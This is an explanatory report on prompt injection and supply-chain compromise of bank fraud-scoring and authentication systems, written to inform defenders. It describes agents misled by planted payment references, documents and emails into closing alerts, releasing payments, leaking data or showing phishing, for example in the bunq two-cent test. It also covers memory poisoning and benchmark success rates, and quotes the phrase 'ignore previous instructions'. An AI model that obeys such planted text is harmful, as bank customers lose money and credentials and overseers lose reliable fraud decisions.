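# Prompt injection and compromised third-party AI scoring services in bank fraud and authentication systems

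## How an outside score becomes a decision, and where an attacker can change it

Banks and payment firms decide many times a second whether to accept a login, a payment or an application for a new account. Computers make most of these decisions, relying heavily on risk scores, which are numbers that estimate how likely a login, payment or applicant is to be fraudulent. A firm can calculate the scores itself or buy them through a scoring API, an outside company's online service that receives details of an event and returns a score. Outside companies see events at many firms, so they may already have a history for a card or phone that is new to one bank.

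The wider view catches more fraud. In a British pilot on a year of past account-to-account payments, Visa's scoring found over 54% of the scams that individual banks' systems had missed, according to the PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), a report by people from the payments industry. Firms also rely on such suppliers when making decisions. In a survey of 202 fraud professionals in FICO's *Fraud in the Age of AI*, 41% named vendors' models as the greatest influence on their fraud decisions, and 28% named in-house models. FICO sells fraud models and ran the survey with Finextra Research, so the gap deserves some caution.

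Buying a risk score moves part of the decision outside the bank. Someone who can alter the score, at the supplier or on its way to the bank, can turn a refusal into an approval without touching the bank's systems. Agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools, add a newer risk. An agent that reads a risk score usually reads the rest of the case file too, and it may follow instructions that a fraudster has planted there.

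### One payment, step by step

Stripe, a payments company, sells a scoring API to businesses that take payments through another processor, and its *Radar risk signals for any payment processor* describes the exchange field by field. A bank's call to its own scoring supplier has much the same parts.

A customer enters card details and presses "pay". The firm's server gathers the amount, the currency, the customer's email address, the card or a token that stands for it, and the identifier of a device session. Stripe's code opens that session in the customer's browser or app to collect technical details of the device. The server sends this data to Stripe with a secret key that identifies the firm. Stripe's model returns a score, a risk level, the time of the evaluation and a recommended action. The server waits for this response before it passes the payment to the processor or refuses it.

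Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes risk scores from 0 to 99, where 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. When Stripe processes the payment, it blocks high-risk payments by default and lets elevated ones through. When another company processes the payment, Stripe can only advise, and its code library allows three values for that advice: continue, request 3-D Secure, or block. 3-D Secure is the card networks' procedure in which the cardholder's bank asks its customer to confirm the payment, often in the bank's app. It is one kind of step-up, an extra identity check triggered by a middling score, so the three values correspond to approval, step-up and block.

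Stripe's *Supported attributes* explains that clients can move the thresholds at 65 and 75. In choosing them, clients must balance missed fraud against annoyed customers. Relatively few payments score near the thresholds. Visa's Cybersource service, which returns a score in under a second, scores most payments between 0 and 9 and high-risk ones between 95 and 99, and Visa says mid-range scores are the hardest to act on. The thresholds matter more to an attacker than the scale does. Stripe's defaults recommend blocking a payment at 75 but not at 74, so a one-point change near the threshold is enough to change the recommendation, and a score of 74 would not look unusual.

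The client cannot check a score by recalculating it, because Stripe's model uses hundreds of risk factors and data from other businesses in its network, which no single client holds. An odd score does not prove tampering either, because Stripe deliberately modifies the score it reports for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform and collect data for the next ones. When an error stops the evaluation, Stripe reports the risk as unknown, and in its sample reply for that case the payment is authorised. If a bank's code handles errors in the same way, an attacker gains as much by making the scorer fail as by corrupting it.

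A supplier can affect a client's decision code without malice. Stripe (2026) changed the score from a whole number to one with two decimal places and moved both the score and the recommended action to new fields. Clients that read the old fields had to rewrite that part of their code. If a client upgraded without doing so, its program would try to read a score that was no longer there, and the result would depend on error-handling code written perhaps years earlier.

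Suppliers differ on who should set the threshold. Fraudio's *Payment Fraud Score* strongly advises clients to automate on the company's recommendation and not on the score. This spares the client some tuning, but it lets the supplier decide where approval ends and blocking begins, and an attacker who controls the reply needs to change only one word to reverse the decision. EBA CLEARING, which runs two large euro payment systems, launched a fraud service in 2024 that, by the PIE task force's account, gives banks a network-wide view of a payment's risk and leaves the decision to them. The client tends to bear the loss in either arrangement. Stripe, for example, holds its clients ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, including any that turn out to be fraudulent.

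### Logins and new accounts

For logins, the same pattern is called risk-based authentication, which means asking for more proof of identity only when the risk score is high. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (2020) sorts login attempts into three classes. An attempt from a familiar device at the usual place and time needs only the password. If the device is unknown but the place and time are usual, the service asks for further proof, such as a code sent by email. If the device is unknown, the location implausible and the hour odd, the service may block the attempt, though services use blocking sparingly because it locks out genuine customers who were wrongly scored as high risk.

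*Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023) describes a working risk-based login system for OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. An administrator sets two thresholds for the risk score. The login succeeds if the score is below the lower threshold, requires a verification code if it is between the two, and is rejected if it is above the upper one. After a login below the lower threshold, the system adds the attempt's features to the user's history, which affects later scores. A single false low score therefore adds the attacker's device to that history, and the attacker's next login may need no tampering.

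A bank has to choose its thresholds empirically. For a large online service, *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) first fixed the share of simulated attackers that the system had to stop and derived the threshold from it. It then replayed every legitimate login in order, using the stored data as it stood at the time of each login, and recorded how often genuine users would have faced an extra check. A threshold chosen this way works only as long as a given score indicates the same level of risk. If the supplier's scores all drift down by ten points, the bank will stop fewer attackers even though its own settings haven't changed.

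Applications for new accounts involve more suppliers. In Mastercard's *Identity Insights for Accounts*, the applicant fills in a form, the bank queries Mastercard's API, and Mastercard returns scores and signals about the person and the device. The bank then approves low-risk applicants, asks medium-risk ones for further authentication, and either refuses high-risk ones or has a person review them. Many banks don't query Mastercard directly. Entrust, which sells identity checks, lets clients add a Mastercard step to their workflow. It collects the applicant's name, email address, phone number and, optionally, physical and IP address, sends them to Mastercard, and passes the evaluation back. Socure's *Mastercard Ekata* describes a similar arrangement on another platform. In both cases, the bank has a contract with one company but bases its decision on a score produced by another. Entrust and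 Socure each act as a relay, a service between a firm and a model or scoring provider that can read, and may be able to change, what passes through.

### Scorers that read numbers and agents that read text

Nearly everything in these exchanges is a number, a category or a true/false value. In Socure's sample reply, the email address is valid, it first appeared 453 days ago, and the IP address has a risk score of 0.117. When an input is text, such as an email address, a conventional scorer mostly uses facts about the text, and it cannot follow written instructions. Typing "approve this payment" into a payment reference has no effect, or at most slightly changes one input among hundreds. A fraudster can still choose inputs that look legitimate, such as an old email account or a connection from the victim's own town. Fraud teams have long dealt with that kind of deception.

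In the agentic variant, a language model acts on the score. Suppose a payment scores 82 and the bank holds it for investigation. An agent opens the alert, fetches the customer's recent payments, reads the payment reference and the customer's messages, and perhaps opens an invoice the customer uploaded. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as closing the alert or releasing the payment. The agent's context, the text the model uses to produce an answer, contains both the bank's instructions and everything the agent has fetched. No hard barrier separates those instructions from text written by outsiders.

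How common is this? The best public survey is Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, where "LLM" stands for large language model. Gabani examined 49 sources, 18 of them on fraud and investigation, and sorted the uses into seven roles:

- a classifier, which labels a case as fraud or not
- a retrieval interface, which draws on stored records for evidence
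- an explanation generator
- an assistant to a human reviewer
- an agent, which works through a case in several steps
- a feature extractor, which turns raw material into inputs for another model
- an escalation component, which helps to route difficult cases onward

An AI component's role limits the damage that planted text can do. A misled explanation generator gives an analyst a false account, which the analyst may still recognize as false, but a misled agent with the right tool can release the money. The feature extractor is riskier than it looks because it turns text into numbers for a conventional model. Planted text could therefore shift a score that people don't expect text to affect.

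Gabani's main finding is that none of the 18 fraud sources reported a clean figure for the time each decision takes, its cost in dollars, or its calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of actual fraud. A bank would want these figures before letting a language model decide on live payments, because the customer is waiting and a threshold is only as good as the probabilities it is applied to. The FAA Framework, one of the most thoroughly documented systems, investigates card fraud in about seven steps per case. Its developers evaluated it on 500 investigations and counted the text it processed, but published no timings, dollar costs or adversarial tests. Gabani concludes that the most defensible design for now keeps fast conventional models on routine cases and reserves language models for explanation, escalation and investigation.

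Gabani's survey found mostly work from universities and telecoms, which barely covers card scoring and account takeover at banks, where banks would most like to see evidence. Gabani worked alone and searched less specifically for timing and cost figures in fraud than for the equivalent evidence in content moderation. Firms also keep such details from criminals, so some banks may well hold good measurements that nobody outside has seen. Their plans are public, though. In FICO's survey, 99% of organisations planned to use agentic AI against fraud within 24 months, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa 62% expected it to play a core or autonomous role.

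### Two ways to corrupt the decision

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Dang's *Prompt Injection*, an article for the German banking association, describes criminals who hide instructions in websites or documents for an AI system to process. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in data that the model reads later, without needing direct access to the model. Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents for its clients, lists places in a bank's data where such text could be put: payment references, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and notes in customer records. These are all untrusted fields, meaning that an outsider can write their content. References in SEPA, the euro payment scheme, are limited to 140 characters, as Positive Security's *Banking AI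 XSS* points out, while an uploaded PDF can hold far more. Blue41 showed that a short injection can be enough in a controlled test with a two-cent transfer at a bank that Petkov's *Untrusted Context Belongs in a Tool Call* identifies as bunq.

Supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches a firm through a supplier, or through software that the firm or supplier depends on. An intruder might break into the scoring company and alter its model, take over the account of a programmer who maintains a library that the company's software loads, or capture a relay. The bank's own defences can all work as intended during the attack. Its server sends a genuine request over an encrypted connection and receives a reply from the right address in the right format, but the score is false. The attack doesn't require a language model, so a bank that uses no agents is still fully exposed to it.

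The two attacks are more dangerous together because each can remove the check that would have stopped the other. Suppose a bank forbids its agent to release any payment that scores 75 or more. If the bank's code enforces that rule, planted text alone cannot get past it, but a lowered score can. Suppose the bank also has the agent review every large payment with a low score. A lowered score alone may then fail, because the agent might notice that the account is new and the amount unusual. An attacker who controls the score and also writes the payment reference can lower the score to get past the rule and use the reference to give the agent an explanation for the new account and unusual amount.

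### Entry points

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted fields, such as payment references and uploaded documents | Anyone who can send a payment, apply for an account or write to the bank | With an agent: false approval, false block, leaked data, or stolen credentials through a phishing message. With a conventional scorer: usually nothing |
| The agent's tools and memory | Outsiders, through planted text that the agent acts on or saves; staff and suppliers who maintain the tools | False approval, false block or leaked data, possibly repeated in later cases |
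| Relays | The relay's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Leaked data and stolen credentials; false approval or false block if the relay can alter replies |
| Vendor software running inside the bank | The vendor's developers, maintainers of the libraries it uses, or an intruder with their access | Stolen credentials and leaked data; false approval or false block if the code handles the score |
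| Vendor model | The vendor's staff, or an intruder in its training or scoring systems | False approval or false block, potentially at every client |
| Feedback labels, the reports of which past events were fraud | Analysts, merchants, customers who dispute payments, and agents that close cases | Gradual false approval of a fraud pattern; false block of a chosen person |
| Code on the customer's device | The customer, a fraudster using a device of their own, or malware | False approval from faked device data; stolen credentials where malware is present |

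Entry points that are easier to reach usually give an attacker less power. Anyone with a bank account can write a payment reference, but the text matters only if an agent later reads it and has the power to do something harmful. Very few people can alter a vendor's model, but those who can could affect all of its clients within hours. Agents with broad powers break this pattern because they let anyone who can fill in a text field gain influence that used to require access to the bank's systems.

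Feedback labels are easy to overlook because their effect is delayed. When a client of Stripe refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the customer's email address and card to the client's default block lists, and its models learn from the report. Someone with access to the refund screen, or an AI agent misled by planted text, could get a genuine customer blocked with a few false reports. If nobody reports a fraud, the model keeps treating the pattern as safe.

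An attacker can also falsify the device data sent for scoring. To score a browser, Mastercard's *Parameters* requires the IP address, the browser's description of itself, the language, the time zone, and the screen's size and colour depth. Software on the device reports all of these except the IP address, so whoever controls the device can make them up. An honest scoring company can still return a low score for a fraudster who has copied the victim's settings. Authenticating the reply doesn't prevent this, because the false data was in the request.

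### What a false score costs

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent at 500 euros each. Based on scores from an outside service, it approves 97% of payments, steps up 2.5% and blocks 0.5%. The 30,000 step-ups and blocks stop 800 of the frauds. The other 200 get through and cost 100,000 euros.

The example's numbers are rounded but plausible. Successful fraud at the invented bank comes to 0.02% of payments. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts the 2024 fraud rate by number across the European Economic Area at 0.015% for card payments, 0.068% for card payments made remotely and 0.002% for credit transfers. The average fraudulent card payment was 76 euros and the average fraudulent credit transfer 2,155 euros, so 500 euros is reasonable for a bank that handles both. The invented scorer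 interrupts about 36 genuine payments for each fraud it stops, compared with 5 in the British pilot, though five out of six of its interruptions are only a step-up.

An attacker who gains control of the scores for a day could crudely force every score low. A subtler attacker could send 50 extra payments of 5,000 euros each from hijacked accounts and change only the scores for those payments, which the scorer would otherwise have stopped.

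| | Payments approved | Stepped up or blocked | Frauds that succeed | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 970,000 | 30,000 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Every score forced low | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 scores changed | 970,050 | 30,000 | 250 | 350,000 |

Forcing every score low adds 400,000 euros of loss, and more if other fraudsters hear about it and join in. The attack is also easy to notice, because daily interventions drop from 30,000 to zero. Much of the money goes to whoever attempts fraud that day, not necessarily to the attacker. Forcing every score high steals no money, but it could stop or delay the bank's 999,000 genuine payments.

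An attacker who changes 50 scores gains 250,000 euros. The number of step-ups and blocks stays the same, and approvals rise by 50. If payments were independent, chance alone would typically shift the number of approvals by about 170 from one day to the next. Weekends and paydays shift it far more. The theft does show in the fraud reports, where cases rise from the usual 200 to 250 and the loss more than triples, but those reports come in only as customers notice that their money is gone.

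## How planted text changes what a fraud or identity agent decides

A fraudster can influence an agent that is working normally by planting text in a case file, because the weakness is in how language models process text.

### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

A language model receives its context as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The bank's instructions, the risk score, the customer's messages and the payment reference all go into the same calculation. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to this design, because the model has no clear mechanism for telling instructions from data.

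Developers insert special tokens to mark where the operator's instructions end and the result of a tool call begins, and they train the model to give the operator's text priority. But the model processes these tokens as input, like the rest of the text. Training makes the model less likely to act on an instruction inside a payment record, but does not reduce the chance to zero, and attackers can search for wording that the training did not cover. Today's language models have no separate channel for data. Databases had a similar problem until programmers began sending commands and customer data separately, so that a database stores a customer's name and never runs it, whatever it contains.

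Planted text is harder to defend against in investigation work because the text in a case file is supposed to influence the result. When a bank employee notes that a customer phoned to confirm a payment, the agent should give that note some weight. A fraudster can put the same words in a payment reference, and the agent may close the alert. A defence that looks only for commands will miss this text because it is a false statement, not an instruction.

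### From a payment reference to a closed alert

Suppose a fraudster sends 4,800 euros from a hijacked account to a new payee, and the payment scores 82 and goes to an agent for investigation. The attack needs nothing more from the fraudster, who has already written the payment reference to look like a note from the bank's own review system. The fake note claims that the customer has confirmed the payment and that the alert is a duplicate to close.

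When an agent chooses which records to retrieve, planted text could steer its search as well as its verdict. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of money-laundering investigations on blockchains, includes an agent that starts with a case identifier, a time window and a few initial transfers. It then uses tools to retrieve more accounts and transfers, choosing where to look next based on what it has read. In a bank's agent with the same design, planted text could steer the search away from the login history that would reveal an unfamiliar device.

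An agent that sees a high score, a new payee and an unusual amount will most likely recommend escalating the alert. If the reference it fetches contains planted text that looks like a confirmation from the customer, the agent becomes more likely to close the alert. It may then write a fluent explanation that cites the confirmation, and an analyst skimming the case would have little reason to doubt it.

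The last step is a tool call that closes the alert or releases the payment. The bank's server receives a valid request from an authorised agent and carries it out. If closing the alert also records the payment as genuine, the scorer receives a false label as feedback. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which proposes a method for sorting money-laundering alerts, lists injection through untrusted documents among the hazards, along with customer data leaking into the model's explanations.

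### Other places to plant text

A payment reference is short, but it stays in the account history, so a fraudster can plant one weeks before the fraudulent payment. A merchant chooses its trading name and often the description on card statements, and this text spreads further because it appears in the records of every customer. However, the payment company that signs up the merchant has a chance to spot an odd name.

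Identity documents give an attacker more opportunity to plant text, because the software that converts an uploaded image or PDF to text may pick up print too small or pale for a person to notice. PowerDMARC, which sells email security, describes a hypothetical case in which hidden text contains an instruction for an onboarding assistant to suppress a serious risk finding. If this happened, the bank would open an account it should have refused, and the summary on file would omit the risk.

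Support messages often arrive as emails, whose formatting can hide text from a human reader. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in August 2026. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then ran an email containing a hidden instruction, along with harmless emails, through an AI summarizer. The hidden text took over every run. Because the summarizer had no safeguards, the test shows how the attack works but gives little indication of its success rate at a bank that has them.

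Some agents save notes for later cases, such as that a certain payee is the customer's landlord, so an attack can outlast the case it began in. If text planted in a payment reference causes an agent to save a false note, the agent will load that note in later investigations as the bank's own knowledge, even if the planted text never appears again. A reviewer of a later case would find the note but not the payment reference that produced it. Forcepoint calls this persistent memory poisoning.

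An attacker can also disguise the characters in the planted text. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes invisible characters and look-alike letters that get text past a safety filter while the model still processes it.

### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The clearest demonstration at a real bank involved the AI assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, tested it.

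The attacker only had to send the customer 0.02 euros with a carefully worded injection in the description field. This required no malware, no access to the customer's phone and no conversation with them. When the customer later opened the app and asked for something routine, such as recent transactions, the assistant fetched the transaction records and passed them all to the model, including the two-cent transfer. The model acted on the text in the description, and the customer saw what looked like a request from the bank to authenticate again.

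This message appeared inside the bank's own app, from the bank's assistant, and could mention the customer's real transactions, whereas an ordinary phishing email comes from outside the bank and usually contains guesses about the recipient.

Bunq's guardrails missed the planted text. In Blue41's tests, a filter flagged a crude injection with high confidence but could not easily distinguish a subtler one from ordinary transaction text when it examined that text alone. The text became dangerous only when the assistant placed it in the context and generated a reply from it, a step that a filter on the description field does not cover.

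Blue41 and bunq discussed addressing the problem by keeping unnecessary transaction fields from the model, clearly separating data from instructions, restricting links in the assistant's replies and monitoring for unusual output. Bunq then made fixes, and the two companies checked together that these worked.

This was a controlled test, reported by the security firm involved, which sells monitoring and recommends it in the same article. A single demonstration also doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. The most important limitation is that the test produced phishing, not a falsified fraud score. However, a customer who follows a false authentication request may hand over both a password and a one-time code, and the fraudster can then pass the step-up check in the bank's risk-based authentication.

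### How often the attack works in tests

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Much of the early work used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 simulated user tasks in four settings. One setting is a bank, where the agent has 11 tools and 16 ordinary tasks, such as summarising statements, and is tested against nine attacker goals.

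Alizadeh and colleagues used those 16 banking tasks to study data leaks. They planted instructions, disguised as a note from the user, for the agent to email personal data to an outsider before continuing its task. Most of the six models they tested leaked some data in about 20% of cases, and Llama-4 did so in 40%. The attacks also lowered most models' completion rates on legitimate tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points, so an injection can leave a customer's task undone even when no data leaks.

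The results depended heavily on what the message asked for. A request for the password alone failed on every model except Llama-4. When the message asked for other personal data but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked that data 93% of the time. Training had apparently taught the models to withhold passwords, but not to check where a request came from. In a wider set of 48 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and most often on tasks that involved extracting data or authorising something. These models are now old, and the first experiment had only 16 tasks, so a single task changes a rate by about six percentage points.

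In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger and newer test, a public competition with 40,000 dollars in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. Each participant could write only in one designated place, such as an email or a web page that the agent would read. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that triages a bank's alert queue could fail in much the same way.

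All 13 models were vulnerable. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that call tools, the kind a bank would use on alerts, were the most vulnerable at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

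Wording mattered less than the choice of model. The most successful strategy, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly above the overall average. Some texts could be reused, however. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These rates may overstate or understate the risk to a bank's own agent. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A fraudster filling in a payment reference knows neither the conversation nor the tool call. But the scoring also discarded many attacks that the agent's reply gave away. With those included, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.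 This higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that closes alerts overnight with nobody reading its replies.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded on the strongest. A fraudster who doesn't know which model a bank uses would therefore benefit from practising on a strong one. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, so changing models can cut the risk considerably. CAISI, the US government centre that took part in the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that users consult such comparisons when choosing a model. It had earlier found that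 DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending out login credentials than leading American ones.

Developers also publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap, with low failure rates for injections typed directly into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside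 content. A bank buying a model for alert investigation needs the rates for this second kind of attack.

System cards go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, again has a section on prompt injection in agents. A bank's own agent will not exactly match any of the published settings, because it has its own tools and instructions.

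### Tests on fraud and money-laundering agents

Few experiments have tested fraud or identity agents. Most of the fraud sources in Gabani's survey contained no adversarial testing, and most of its evidence on investigation agents came from three systems. One of them, the FAA Framework, mixes trusted structured evidence with untrusted free text, the combination that makes injection possible. Zeng and colleagues add that researchers still validate many defences for financial AI on simplified benchmarks, and that attacks on agents develop faster than peer review.

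*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It simulates 31 financial workflows, including six in compliance and anti-money-laundering and four in payments. The agents can change the databases they work on, so an attack succeeds only if a forbidden business action takes place, not if the agent only says something wrong. The researchers defined 107 weaknesses from real regulatory violations and tried eight attack techniques on each. The table gives results for four of the ten models, in percent.

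| Model | Compliance and anti-money-laundering | Payments | All six business areas | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 34.9 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.1 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 86.0 |

The three most resistant of the ten models were weakest in compliance and anti-money-laundering, out of six areas, so a good overall score doesn't show that a model is safe for alert work. Unlike the attacks in this section, these are mostly prompts put to the agent directly, in which the attacker plays a role, impersonates an authority or makes an emotional appeal. They show how far a persuasive user can push such an agent, but text planted in a case file could succeed more or less often. Public discussion of agents that check identity documents consists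 largely of scenarios like PowerDMARC's.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attack that succeeds only 0.5% of the time is likely to work at least once if the attacker can try it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% and 200 attempts, that is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance first exceeds 50% at attempt 139.

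| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. In Yang and colleagues' test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 7.4% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, at least one of the eight techniques would have worked on 46% of the weaknesses, but the measured figure was 20.6%. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, 20 independent attempts at 17.8% each would give a 98% chance of success, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because almost every attack fails on some tasks, while attacks on others succeed early, so more attempts on the harder tasks add little. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk when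 its input is an average over many different tasks.

Dependence can also favour the attacker. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes all the failed attempts by people still looking for an attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who has access to the same model as the bank can test attacks in private and send the bank only the text that worked. These tests will be imperfect because the attacker has to guess the bank's instructions and tools.

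What an attacker spends or risks on each attempt depends on the target. Against a customer assistant like bunq's, an attacker can send two-cent transfers to 200 customers for four euros. Against an alert-investigation agent, every attempt needs a payment or application suspicious enough to raise an alert, and the fraudster may lose a hijacked account if it fails. This probably protects banks more than the agents' resistance to planted text does, whichever of the success rates above applies, but it protects them less against organised groups that control many accounts.

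A bank handles so many alerts that attackers get repeated chances to fool its agent. The hypothetical bank with 1,000,000 payments a day blocks 5,000 of them. Suppose an agent reviews those 5,000 and can release them, and fraudsters have planted text in 50. If the planted text works 0.5% of the time, the agent would wrongly release one payment every four days on average. At 2%, it would release one a day.

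### Attacks on live systems

Public evidence of real attempts at these attacks comes mainly from websites, because researchers can't see banks' case files. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, presents Forcepoint's findings, published on April 22, 2026. The company searched live web pages for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and selected ten examples.

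Two of the ten were attempts to get money. One, hidden in a page's code, contained step-by-step directions for sending 5,000 dollars through PayPal, and the other directed agents to a donation link. Both target an agent that pays on a visitor's behalf, which is a different problem from an attack on a bank's own fraud agent. Others were attempts to obtain secret keys or delete files. Some look closer to pranks or self-promotion, including one with an instruction to write a poem about corn and another with instructions to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors can embed instructions in pages just as adversaries can.

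Sewani describes the payloads as weaponised, but documents no payment that an agent made because of them. Searching for stock phrases also finds the crudest texts and would miss one as subtle as Blue41's. Google searched more widely in the same month, using a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Its search covered static sites such as blogs and forums, so it could not have found planted text in a payment record or an uploaded document either.

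The ten examples in Forcepoint's research were all on web pages, and none targeted a bank's assistant. PowerDMARC goes further than this evidence when it cites the research to warn that hackers are planting payloads in routine documents to hijack financial AI assistants.

The nearest parallel to an AI fraud reviewer is an AI ad reviewer, which, like an alert-investigation agent, reads material from the party that wants its approval. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 documented 22 techniques and what it describes as the first observed case of someone using indirect prompt injection to get past an AI ad reviewer.

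## Building an agent that planted text cannot steer into a harmful action

No language model yet resists every injection, so a bank must assume that planted text will sometimes fool its agent and limit what a fooled agent can do. The most resistant model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker used the full budget.

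### Whether to use an agent, and what it should read

The surest protection is to leave the language model out, because a conventional scorer cannot follow instructions in a payment reference. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the April 2026 study of money-laundering alerts, compared several ways of ranking alerts on a scale where 1 is perfect. A conventional model that learns from the network of transactions scored 0.69, while a language model given only the alert and its transactions scored 0.52. The language model scored higher than the conventional one, at 0.71, only when the system also retrieved policies, customer records and similar cases for it.

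Without an agent, analysts must read the messages and documents themselves, and the queue grows if there are too few analysts. A compromise is to let a language model write summaries but give it no tools, so it cannot close an alert.

If the bank does want an agent, it should next remove the untrusted fields that the agent can do without. Ordinary code can replace a payment reference with facts about it, such as whether it matches the references on earlier payments to the same payee. A fraudster can still influence those facts, but cannot use them to write the agent a message. Removing text also removes evidence, since some frauds are visible only in text, as when a customer writes that a caller told them to move their savings. This protection tends to fail without anyone noticing. A developer adds a field, or a tool starts returning whole records, and the raw text unintentionally ends up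 back in the agent's context.

### Marking, training and filtering

Some outside text has to stay in the model's input, and developers have three common ways to keep the model from following instructions planted in it. The simplest is to change the prompt. In spotlighting, developers wrap the outside text in markers and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. In sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the outside text. Developers can also train the model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the original task. The third way is to filter the text before the model reads it, using either a small classifier that scores each sentence and deletes those that look like instructions, or a second language model that removes them.

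These methods stop crude attacks but do much worse when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences based on prompting, training and filtering, some meant to stop users misusing a model and others to stop prompt injection. Its attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, a fixed set of attacks worked as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers allowed the attacker large amounts of computing power, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a typical fraudster would manage.

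*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled a weaker attacker who sees only whether an attempt worked. A language model uses those results to rewrite the planted text over six rounds. The table shows the percentages of attacks that succeeded and tasks that were completed in banking, messaging and travel, for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
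|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
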